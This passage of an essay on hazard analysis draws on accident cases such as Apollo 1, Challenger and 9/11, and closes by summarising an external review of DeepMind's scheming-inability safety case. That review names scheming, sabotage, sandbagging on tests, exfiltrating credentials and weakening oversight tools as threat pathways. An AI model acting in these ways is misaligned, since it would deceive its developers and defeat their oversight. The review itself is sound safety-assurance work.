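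The log entry shows that analysts did not miss the Nimrod's duct hazard. FlightGlobal also reported that the RAF had confirmed that the risk of fuel venting onto the hot pipe was identified during flight testing. Whether the project team could have known about the overflow too depends on when those test results were produced and who received them.

The evidence that anyone ignored the fire hazard is weaker. At the inquest, the officer who had led the project team admitted mistakes in the hazard assessment, which could have identified the fault, Army Technology reported. According to a BBC report of the inquest, reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, assessors graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" in August 2004. That is hard to fit with Haddon-Cave's account, in which BAE Systems left H73 unclassified and the project team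 later called it tolerable. On both accounts, somebody gave the hazard a reassuring rating before the accident. If the people responsible believed the rating, they did not knowingly ignore a serious danger, but they had no adequate grounds for the belief. The evidence fits a hazard that was never properly assessed better than one that was missed or ignored.

For most of the chemical accidents, the public record shows that the companies could have known about the hazards. Finding out whether each company did know would require its hazard analysis, safety data and review minutes. Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's partial order predate the Aloha accident, so the cracking joints were a known hazard. To support the claim that nobody could have foreseen the loss of the roof, Downer would need to show that Boeing's test reports and engineers' correspondence contained no earlier warnings that small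 cracks might join up.

A lack of documents about a hazard is evidence that it was missed, but only if someone who knew about it would probably have written it down. A warehouse cleaner, for example, may have told a supervisor about a blocked aisle, and no search of the files could reveal that.

Investigators can also test for hindsight by giving the log as it stood before the accident to engineers who have not heard of the accident, and asking which ten entries they would work on first. If most of them choose the hazard that later caused the accident, it stood out at the time. If few do, the investigators probably consider it important only because they know the outcome.

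## Why organisations fail to imagine hazards or to act on them

Investigators who conclude that an organisation missed a hazard sometimes blame a failure of imagination. Taken literally, the phrase means that the hazard went unidentified because the people responsible had the facts they needed but did not conceive of the harmful event in time to guard against it. People also use the phrase for dangers that somebody had described in advance but nobody with authority took seriously. Better hazard identification would not help in those cases.

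### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a cabin fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a countdown at Cape Kennedy, in a spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. According to Time's *Space Blind Spot*, the cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure and contained about 70 pounds of flammable material, and the hatch took 90 seconds to open. In orbit the oxygen would have been at about a third of that pressure, and the crew could have put out a fire by venting the oxygen into space.

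NASA had not classed the Apollo 1 test as hazardous. In the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident*, the transcript of a 1967 hearing, Floyd Thompson, who led the inquiry, explained that NASA's criteria dealt with hypergolic fuels, which ignite when they touch each other. NASA had classed vacuum-chamber tests of the same spacecraft as hazardous, but only because of the vacuum. Neither criterion concerned oxygen. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, adds that the site's safety office considered the classification the key to the inquiry, because a hazardous test would have triggered special procedures. No fire or medical team stood by during the test, and the first doctors arrived about 12 minutes after the crew reported the fire.

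NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, an extract from a Senate committee's report, gives the only explanation that officials offered. A fire needs oxygen, something to burn and a source of ignition, and they believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. NASA had dealt with the ignition sources it knew about, in a spacecraft with miles of wiring, and concluded that none remained. Concluding that a system is safe because every hazard in its log has been dealt with is the same inference. The investigators never established for certain what started the fire.

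Past success made the conclusion look safer. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the inquiry board, told the senators that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience with pure oxygen. Even if all those hours had been free of fire and identical to the test, the rule of three would support only the claim that fires occurred less than once per 1,000 hours. The conditions were not identical, because the test was the first time anyone had filled the spacecraft with pure oxygen at that pressure on the launch pad.

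Several people had nevertheless pointed out the danger. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, records that in September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, about fires on the ground. In 1965 Shea and his colleagues had discussed cabin fires, mostly in space, and decided that the best protection was to keep flammable materials out. *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology, records that the medical director, Charles Berry, wrote on 4 January 1967 that there was no unified programme for controlling such materials. *Further Study Of Fire Problem In Spacecraft*, a 1967 newspaper article, reports that earlier studies had "largely discounted" a fire on the pad.

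The phrase "failure of imagination" is often credited to Borman. In the television drama *From the Earth to the Moon* (1998), as quoted on IMDb, his character tells the senators that it caused the fire. But in his recorded exchanges with two of the senators, Borman said that NASA had studied fire in flight but "did not consider this problem sufficiently for test on the ground", and that it had overlooked the potential hazard.

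The phrase is accurate for some of those responsible. Leland Atwood, president of the company that built the spacecraft, told Congress that danger in a test without fuel would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension". It does not fit Shea, who had received a specific warning four months earlier. The organisation as a whole had considered the possibility of a fire but had no step at which this could change how it classed the test.

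### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission made the phrase "failure of imagination" famous. In the chapter of its report titled "Foresight—and Hindsight", it found four kinds of failure: in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. But it also wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". The table shows what some parts of the US government had considered before the attacks.

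| Who | What they considered | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, in a 1998 exercise | Terrorists fly a small jet full of explosives towards Washington | Pentagon officials could send up fighters but had no mechanism for getting the President's orders on using force; nobody resolved the problem |
| The FAA's security intelligence office, August 1999 | A suicide hijacking | Analysts judged it unlikely, because it gave no chance to negotiate for prisoners |
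| NORAD, the North American air defence command | A hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon | Planners dropped the idea from an exercise as unrealistic and a distraction |
| A Justice Department lawyer, on his own initiative | The legal issues in shooting down a hijacked aircraft | He wrote an analysis |

Like Boeing's reasoning about pilots, the FAA's relied on an assumption about how people would behave. Its analysts identified the hazard but set it aside because they believed al-Qaeda hijackers would want to bargain. The Commission comments that analysts could have examined what kind of dialogue al-Qaeda wanted, but the CIA produced no assessment of hijacking scenarios.

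Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably hundreds of thousands. The Commission accepted part of this point. It wanted government to make imagination routine, so that it would not depend on one expert having the right idea. Intelligence agencies had developed a method for this during the Cold War:

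1. think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack;
2. identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities;
3. collect intelligence on those signs, where feasible;
4. build defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least get earlier warning.

The Commission found no evidence that agencies regularly applied the method to terrorism, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It believed that analysts who did so would soon have noticed that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. That would have led them to flight schools, and an FBI agent in Arizona had written to headquarters that al-Qaeda members were training at schools there. Without a list of signs, nobody had a particular reason to notice that memo among the others. The Commission made this judgement in hindsight, a handicap it acknowledged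 at the start of the chapter.

### Warnings that nobody connects

The British sociologist Barry Turner offered an explanation for such cases in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which was based on official reports into British accidents. He called the time before a disaster the incubation period, when events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards pile up without anyone noticing the contradiction.

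Turner identified several reasons why organisations miss hazards or fail to act on them. Information can be split between people or firms, and experts can dismiss complaints from outsiders. An organisation may also solve a visible problem and believe it has dealt with the danger, an effect Turner called the decoy. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery's waste tip slid onto a school and houses in 1966, killing 144 people. Residents had campaigned against the dumping of fine, wet waste, and once the dumping stopped, the tip seemed less of a threat.

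Apollo fits the first of these reasons well. One of the inquiry's panels found that several organisations controlled where flammable materials were placed and tended to act independently. Engineers tested small samples of each material but not the arrangement in the cabin, which turned out to matter a great deal. Turner looked only at organisations that had disasters, so his cases cannot show how often warnings go unread without a disaster following.

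Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, studied why experts do not believe reports of things they have never seen. In 1946 an American radiologist described a pattern of unexplained fractures in young children, but most doctors did not recognise until the 1960s that parents were beating them. According to Westrum, paediatricians reasoned that they would know if parents were doing this. He called this the fallacy of centrality. It is Walton's argument from ignorance, made by people who overestimate how much information reaches them. A site director who says that his staff would have told him about blocked escape routes is making the same mistake.

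Westrum attributed the failure to imagine hazards to a lack of requisite imagination, his term for the ability to anticipate what might go wrong. He thought this ability depended largely on how an organisation treats bad news. Some organisations punish the person who brings it, some leave it to the proper channels, and some look for it and reward people who report it. The idea is plausible, but an investigator who already knows about an accident can easily put the organisation in the wrong group.

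### Damage that becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, a process that does not require anyone to hide or overlook anything. People observe a departure from the design, study it, find a reason to accept it, and carry on. They then judge the next departure against the one they accepted.

The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were meant to keep burning gas from escaping. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but on the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers investigated, concluded that the ring would still seal, and approved further flights. When erosion returned on later flights, they could point to that decision and to the successful flights since.

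NASA also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed in a test. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. NASA's engineers did not understand why the damage varied from flight to flight, so they could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

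In January 1985, on a space shuttle launched after a cold night, gas got past the first ring sealing a joint in a booster rocket. That summer, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joint on the 1985 flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

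In that discussion, the participants compared only the flights with ring damage. One of these had taken place at 75°F, so cold did not seem decisive. The investigators added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300. NASA had the evidence that cold was dangerous, but part of it came from the undamaged flights, which the participants had left out.

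NASA responded in a similar way to foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle, but foam came off on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had pictures, and NASA came to treat it as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA went ahead with the next flights. In January 2003 another piece struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Investigators later fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

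Experiments support part of Vaughan's explanation. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people who learned of an earlier near miss chose a riskier course than people who did not, apparently because they treated the near miss as a success. But normalisation explains the years before Challenger better than the night before the launch, when the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal and said so, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was acceptable, and so did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

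### Biases in safety cases and workshops

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will collect successful tests and tend to read unclear results as harmless. Leveson recommends asking analysts to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated the bias in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many assumed the rule was "going up in twos", proposed sets that fitted their guess, and were told each time that the set was correct, because the real rule was any three ascending numbers. Only six found it without first announcing a wrong one. To expose the mistake, they had to try a set they expected to be wrong, such as 1,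 2, 3. Similarly, the warehouse engineers could confirm a hundred times that trucks halt when they lose the wireless signal and never ask whether halting is always safe.

Leveson's criticism is fair, but the bias is not limited to safety cases. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had the same bias, although aircraft certification does not require a safety case.

Hazard workshops may lose ideas because people work in groups. In experiments, four people brainstorming together usually produce fewer different ideas than four people working alone whose lists are then combined. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that this happens mainly because only one person can speak at a time, so the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait. Groups also tend to discuss what all their members already know. In a 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu and colleagues, groups were eight times less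 likely to find the right answer when members held different pieces of the information than when everyone had all of it. Most participants in this research were students working on artificial problems. HAZOP leaders use guidewords to draw out ideas, which may reduce the loss, but researchers have rarely measured these effects in hazard workshops.

Deference to senior people can keep a concern out of the record. In a 1966 American study, 21 of 22 nurses prepared to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug because a doctor they did not know ordered it by telephone. When other researchers repeated the test in 1977 with a well-known drug and nurses who could talk to colleagues, only two of 18 prepared to give the overdose. This suggests that junior engineers will speak up more readily in meetings about equipment they know, if they can check their concern with a colleague first.

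The evidence on time pressure is mixed. After the Apollo fire, Kranz told his flight control team that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and had shut out problems they saw every day (Kranz, 2019, *NASA Exploration Plans*). Borman told the Senate that in almost five years he had never seen NASA neglect an item identified as affecting crew safety. Both accounts can be true, because a hurried team may act on every hazard it identifies but spend too little time looking for others.

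Pay also gives people who write safety cases a reason to stop looking for hazards. They are usually employees of the company that wants approval, or consultants who hope the company will hire them again. This can affect even honest people, because an extra week of searching always costs money, may delay the project, and can only add hazards to the log.

### Whether the phrase excuses too much

Critics object that the phrase "failure of imagination" can protect people who knew about a hazard and chose not to act. A lack of imagination is easier to forgive than a bad decision because people don't choose it. In May 2002 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said she did not think anyone could have predicted that terrorists would fly aircraft into the World Trade Center. In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, testimony to a House committee, Hoffman (2025) doubts that the attacks were fundamentally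 an intelligence failure and notes that the President's briefing of August 2001 was the thirty-sixth warning of its kind. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot and Nothing* quotes an official finding that the CIA, the FBI or both had four apparent chances in 2001 to resume the search for two of the hijackers. The agencies could have resumed it without imagining an airliner as a weapon.

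The best reply is that people can know of a danger in general without understanding it well enough to act. The Commission points out that even Clarke, who asked Rice a week before the attacks to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of "hundreds" of dead Americans, not thousands. The Commission also listed imagination as only one of four failures, so it did not excuse the other three.

This reply justifies a narrower use of the phrase. The phrase fits Atwood, and perhaps officials who knew of al-Qaeda but could not picture the scale of the attack. It does not fit the Challenger launch, where engineers had described the failure in advance, or the Nimrod, where the fire risk was already in the log. For the two hijackers, "management", another of the Commission's categories, is more accurate. Yet 25 years after the attacks, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee used only the phrase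 about imagination when he drew lessons from them.

An organisation that attributes an accident to a failure of imagination will probably hold more hazard workshops, which would have done little for Thiokol's engineers. They needed a rule requiring managers to have new evidence before overturning a recommendation against launching.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Few of the proposed remedies have been tested on real hazard analyses. The evidence for one of them, asking people to list hazards alone before they meet, comes from the brainstorming experiments. This remedy needs few resources and lets junior staff record a concern before a senior colleague has spoken.

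Another method is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it on 178 people in 2010 and found that it lowered their confidence in a plan more than other forms of critique did. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but the researchers did not measure whether people found more of the real problems.

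Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement and found that groups produced more and better ideas when one member truly held the opposing view. An engineer assigned to attack the safety case may therefore be less useful than one who already doubts it, though the experiment did not involve safety. The Commission's four-step method has a long history in military intelligence, but its value against terrorism is the Commission's own judgement.

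After the Apollo fire, NASA changed how it tested, building a full-size model of the cabin, arranging the materials as they had been in the spacecraft, and setting it alight. Its second attempt closely reproduced the original fire. Thompson admitted that the inquiry board would not have recommended such a test before the accident. By burning the model, engineers could see how one material ignited the next without having to predict it, but someone still had to think of testing for a fire.

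The strongest evidence concerns pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Because the auditors were measuring known pollutants, it also provides no evidence that independent pay would help reviewers notice more hazards, though it might make them more willing to report those they have noticed.

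## How reviewers test a hazard list for gaps

Independent pay may make reviewers more willing to report a missing hazard, but they have to find it first. The log is little help, because its entries come from the same search that missed the hazard. Reviewers need to compare the log with something else, such as a search of their own or accident reports from similar systems. Suppose the warehouse company hires an outside reviewer and gives her two weeks with the log before the director decides on the trucks.

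### What regulators ask of reviewers

Conlin and colleagues divide a regulator's assessment into validation, which judges whether the argument is complete and strong enough for its claim, and verification, which checks the data and confirms that people do what the safety case describes. A reviewer who only verifies could confirm that every test result in the log is correct without ever asking whether a hazard is missing.

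Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects operators to identify faults in a systematic, auditable and comprehensive way. It tells its inspectors that repeating this work is neither possible nor necessary, especially for a complex plant. Inspectors instead sample the process the operator followed, the people who took part, the documents and the final list. They also confirm that the operator chose suitable techniques, sometimes more than one.

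The consultation draft of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) says that operators should write safety cases that can be independently reviewed. It defines a complete safety case as one that considers all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards. Inspectors cannot check completeness directly, because the only list meant to include every fault is the one under review.

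The Civil Aviation Authority tells airports and air traffic services to aim to reduce the likelihood of all accidents that a change may cause, not only to manage the severity and rate of a particular hazard. A reviewer who follows this asks what accidents the trucks could cause before she looks at any entry in the log.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, consists largely of lists of topics for a safety case to cover. A developer who leaves out a topic often has to explain why it does not apply. The standard also calls for an independent assessment. The lists give a reviewer something definite to check, but a developer can address every topic and still miss a hazard that the standard's writers had not thought of.

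### Searching before reading the log

The reviewer begins with a description of the trucks and the building and leaves the log unopened. She writes down the hazards she can think of, and only then compares the two lists. The auditors who compared military hazard logs for Caseley and colleagues sorted the entries into four groups:

- entries with equivalent wording;
- entries with different wording but clearly the same meaning;
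- single entries that corresponded to several on the other list;
- entries with no counterpart.

The auditors sorted the easy matches quickly and had the most trouble with entries that corresponded to several others. If one of the reviewer's hazards has no counterpart, the engineers then have to add it to the log, show which entry covers it, or explain why it cannot happen.

The reviewer searches for hazards before reading the log because the log would influence her. Someone who has just read twenty entries, mostly about collisions, will probably think of another collision. On a large site, she can search one area thoroughly instead of the whole system. If she finds ten hazards at the loading dock and the log has only seven of them, the log probably has gaps elsewhere too. Its true coverage of the dock is probably below 70%, because the hazards that are easier for her to find are also more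 likely to be in the log.

This test can reveal hazards that the engineers overlooked through habit or haste, but how well it works depends on where the reviewer gets her description of the system. If she works from the engineers' diagram, which leaves out the fire alarm, she will probably miss the blocked escape route, as they did.

### Comparing the log with accidents elsewhere

For the next test, the reviewer collects reports of accidents and near misses in similar systems and lists the factors that contributed to each one. For each factor, she looks for a log entry that covers it and asks whether the control in that entry would have prevented the accident. She checks the control because an entry can name the right hazard but list an inadequate control, as a "tsunami" entry would have done at Fukushima.

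The reviewer also has to decide which systems are similar enough for their reports to be useful. Reports about other driverless trucks are an obvious choice, but she might learn more about fire alarms from reports about automatic doors. A narrow choice makes the hazard log look more complete because it leaves out reports that could reveal gaps.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because designers and regulators have built up lists of reactor faults over several decades. The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats lists published by the US regulator and the IAEA as a significant benchmark. Its inspectors should still ask why the operator's list suits the design, given any novel features, the services the design depends on, the site and recent operating experience.

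The comparison works well for finding hazards that others have already documented, such as the reactions behind most of the chemical accidents and the allergic reactions missing from Hawkins's insulin pump log. It reveals little about a new feature. Caseley and colleagues note that a system's owners may scrap it before accidents have revealed all its hazards.

### Walking the boundary

The reviewer follows every line that crosses the edge of the diagram. At each one she asks what comes in, what happens if it stops or changes, and what the system sends out. She repeats the questions for each operating mode. For the trucks, she might list six neighbours (the power supply, the wireless network, the fire alarm, the floor, the staff and the visiting lorries) and five modes (normal running, start-up, charging, maintenance and emergencies). She could discuss the resulting 30 combinations in two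 days, at half an hour each.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation says operating modes matter because, during maintenance, workers deliberately bypass barriers, safety systems may be in a different state, and people are often in different places. A modification can itself cause a fault, as can failing to return the plant to its designed state afterwards. Inspectors also look at shared services such as electricity, cooling water and compressed air, because losing one can cause faults in several facilities at once.

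This is the test most likely to reveal the blocked escape route. When the reviewer reaches the fire alarm in normal running, she asks what it switches off. An electrician tells her it cuts power to the wireless network, and she reads in entry 12 of the log what the trucks do next. She would miss the hazard if nobody on site knew how the alarm was wired, or if she left the alarm off her list of neighbours. A walk round the boundary also reveals little about hazards inside a component, such as an error in the traffic computer's program.

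### Exclusions, open entries and dates

To find excluded hazards, the reviewer collects every statement that limits the analysis, including those in the scope statement, the assumptions and the supplier's manual. She applies the five tests for a legitimate exclusion to each statement. If it names another party, she asks that party for the analysis that supposedly covers the hazard. She also counts the hazard log entries that have no assessment or control. Anyone reading the Nimrod reports could have done this. Finally, she compares old versions of the log with the current one and asks what happened to any missing entries.

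Nuclear operators have to justify each fault they leave out of the design basis analysis. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, showing that a fault is too rare or too minor for that analysis may take at least as much evidence as analysing it. Inspectors should look closely at the assumptions. For example, they generally expect the operator to assume that a worker stays at the point of greatest dose for the maximum time.

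Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft principles, an operator may leave out internal faults expected less than about once in 100,000 years, but must still show by other means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The draft also warns operators not to avoid the requirements by splitting up events that lead to similar fault sequences, since each part could fall below the cut-off even if their total frequency did not.

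Tracing exclusions can reveal only hazards that somebody knew about, but the dates in the hazard log can provide some evidence about the others. The reviewer notes when each hazard first appeared in the log and what people were doing at the time. Caseley and colleagues describe earlier work that found tracking hazards from identification to closure useful for managing a project's safety. They suggest using the same record to see what a HAZOP contributed.

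| Activity | Hours of searching | New hazards |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 16 | 14 |
| Design reviews over the next two months | 30 | 1 |
| Trials with the trucks running | 40 | 5 |

Before the trials, the log appeared almost complete, since two months of reviews had added only one entry. The trials then revealed five hazards, on average one every eight hours. The reviewer should ask when the last of the five appeared. If it appeared on the final afternoon, the company stopped the trials too early. If all twenty entries have the same date, she can conclude from the dates only that nobody has added anything since.

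A long period without new entries can mean that few hazards are left, that nobody was looking, or that the search method had already found all the hazards it could. Reviewers cannot tell which from the entry dates unless the company also recorded the hours and methods of each search.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

The remaining tests start from the safety case instead of the log. To enumerate defeaters, the reviewer goes through every claim and every step between claims, adding an "unless" clause to each. Gohar and colleagues give the example that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. For the trucks, she might write that a truck halts safely when it loses its signal, unless it halts in an escape aisle. Engineers then have to answer each doubt, change the design, or accept the remaining risk.

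Reviewers can test a written argument thoroughly by raising doubts about its claims. But a missing hazard has no claim to doubt, unless the safety case states that its hazard list is complete. The work also takes a lot of time and depends on the reviewer's judgement and creativity. Gohar and colleagues report that some organisations do a single round, while others return to the riskiest areas in further rounds.

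A counter-case is a full argument for the opposite conclusion. The reviewer assumes that the trucks will hurt someone within a year and gathers the strongest evidence she can find for this. She might combine the wet floor by the dock in winter, the speed limit set for dry floors and the temporary staff who arrive in December. Each of these could seem harmless when the engineers assessed it alone, so a counter-case is a good way to find dangerous combinations. But a detailed story can be convincing without being likely, so she needs evidence for each part of it.

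Reviewers can also write a counter-case for the weaker conclusion that the developer has not shown the system to be safe. This conclusion is much easier to defend, and a reviewer who demands enough evidence could probably defend it against almost any safety case. Readers therefore need to know which conclusion a counter-case supports.

### An outside review of an AI safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not able to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed this safety case using Assurance 2.0, the approach Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months. They had experience in safety engineering,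 AI evaluation and governance, but some had never worked on a safety case.

DeepMind's argument had two parts:

- A misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, because it did poorly in tests of both.

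DeepMind also described three threat models: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions. The reviewers considered these a useful start but found no argument that the three were complete, no indication that DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis, and no structured record of causes, consequences and severity. The safety case therefore depended on the first part of the argument to rule out every other route to severe harm. If a route needed neither stealth nor awareness, the test results would provide no evidence about it.

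To look for such routes, the reviewers first drew a model of the system as DeepMind's staff might use it. It had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself. They then held a brainstorming session and developed four pathways:

- a misaligned model weakens the safety tools that DeepMind will later use on its successor;
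- staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are responsible for;
- a misaligned model causes severe harm directly;
- an employee mistakenly creates the conditions in which a model causes severe harm.

The last pathway is the most serious challenge to DeepMind's argument. The reviewers worked out three examples of it.

| Employee's mistake | What follows | Abilities the reviewers considered necessary |
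|---|---|---|
| A researcher tests a model in an environment with privileged access and an open internet connection | The model sends login details outside the company and gains a lasting foothold there | Cybersecurity skills and long-term planning |
| An engineer lets a coding assistant change systems close to live services | A colleague approves a change that later brings down cloud customers | Writing and changing code |
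| A security engineer rushes through a fix written by an AI tool | The fix contains a weakness that attackers exploit | Cybersecurity skills and writing code |

In all three examples, the reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary, so the harm could happen even if DeepMind's test results were correct. They rated the examples moderately plausible, based on their own judgement rather than data on how often such mistakes occur. The first example is less convincing than the other two, since a model that sets itself up outside the company seems to need some awareness of its situation.

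DeepMind's top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", did not mention scheming. This weakens one reply DeepMind could make, that employees' mistakes are outside the scope of a safety case about scheming. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other pathways.

### Counter-examples, defeaters and three counter-cases

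DeepMind had argued that causing severe harm would require exceptional stealth, because employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers looked for events that contradicted this claim about employees and found two in which nobody needed stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

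Knight Capital is a weak example because it lost less than half of $1 billion, the threshold for severe harm that the reviewers set themselves, since DeepMind had not set one. The Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike outage were also both accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about how well companies prevent sabotage. The outage does show that a single bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, and a saboteur's change might pass the same checks.

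Two of the reviewers then each listed defeaters for one branch of the argument before criticising each other's work. The published list has 20 entries, and they note that DeepMind had already raised ten. One of those ten is that an AI might act too fast for human overseers. One of the new ones is that a model's instructions may contain information it would otherwise need situational awareness to work out.

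The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file. Repeated searches with one checklist add little for the same reason.

Finally, they wrote three counter-cases:

- The test results did not justify the claim that the model lacked the two abilities, partly because a model might deliberately do badly in tests.
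- DeepMind had not specified the human oversight it relied on, and people who check an AI's work can become tired, rushed or too trusting.
- Tests of the model were not enough without evidence about how the organisation controls changes, protects its testing tools and responds to commercial pressure.

The reviewers state that these counter-cases are meant to show that DeepMind had not justified its claim, not that severe harm will occur. Some of the reviewers' demands, such as proof that a model did not underperform on purpose, would be hard for any developer to meet. The missing pathways are the stronger criticism because DeepMind can check them one at a time.

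### DeepMind's position and what the reviewers could see

According to the reviewers, DeepMind acknowledged that the defeaters it had listed were important but expected its safety case to hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months. Before the review began, DeepMind clarified what its top-level claim meant. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned. DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end of the review, but the published version does not include a reply from the company.

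It is also unclear how DeepMind used the safety case. The document accompanying Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy the model, but if DeepMind meant it as research, the lack of a hazard log is a much smaller fault. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to one company.

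The reviewers had no access to any hazard analysis that DeepMind might have kept internally. The absence of a hazard log from a published paper is weak evidence that no log exists, and the reviewers said only that they had not seen one. They spent part of the three months reconstructing the system model and risk analysis they would have liked to receive. According to Caseley and colleagues, auditors of British military projects usually have better access, because the Ministry of Defence normally negotiates for them to see all the design documents.

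### Why reviewers miss gaps too

Reviewers disagree. In the Greenwell study, the two readers' findings overlapped little. In the DeepMind review, the two members who listed defeaters began with different branches of the argument, so their lists don't show how much the reviewers would have disagreed. If both had worked through the whole argument separately, the overlap between their lists would have given some idea of how much both had missed.

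The review provides some evidence for having reviewers read alone first. Barrett and colleagues report that the members' initial notes, taken together, contained many of the concerns that the team later developed through structured work. Members with more experience of AI and safety cases identified more of these concerns. At the end, the team found four significant points in the notes that it had not followed up, including that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing.

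The reviewers had read DeepMind's safety case before they brainstormed their own pathways, so they already knew its three threat models and its emphasis on stealth and awareness. They recommend that other reviewers make their own assessment before seeing the developer's analysis. They did not argue that their four pathways were complete, and they listed further risks for others to investigate, such as many copies of a model acting together. They did not need a complete list, since a single valid new pathway is enough to refute a claim that the developer's list is complete.

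Reviewers often share the developer's training and read the same literature, so they are likely to overlook some of the same hazards. Using the same software as the developer could also have this effect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft asks operators to make clear where artificial intelligence has substantially influenced a safety case. A reviewer who knows this can avoid using the same tool to search for missing hazards.

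Reviewers may also favour their own methods. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and the team concluded that it had worked well. No second team reviewed the same safety case without it, so it is unclear how many of the findings came from the method and how many from six experienced people reading carefully.

### When a reviewer can stop

Rejecting a hazard list takes less work than accepting it. A reviewer who finds one important hazard missing can return the list to the engineers and stop reviewing until they respond. Barrett and colleagues say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected DeepMind's safety case early and asked for the missing analysis before spending more time on it.

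Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a credible estimate of the risk is low enough, such as a one in a million chance per year that an individual dies in an accident at the site. This is a sensible way to divide time between known hazards, but reviewers can't use it to decide when to stop looking for gaps, because the estimate leaves out hazards that nobody has identified.

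A rule that a reviewer can defend has to concern the search. For the warehouse, she could agree with the director at the start that she will finish when:

1. she has applied all seven tests, at least one of them starting from something the engineers did not supply;
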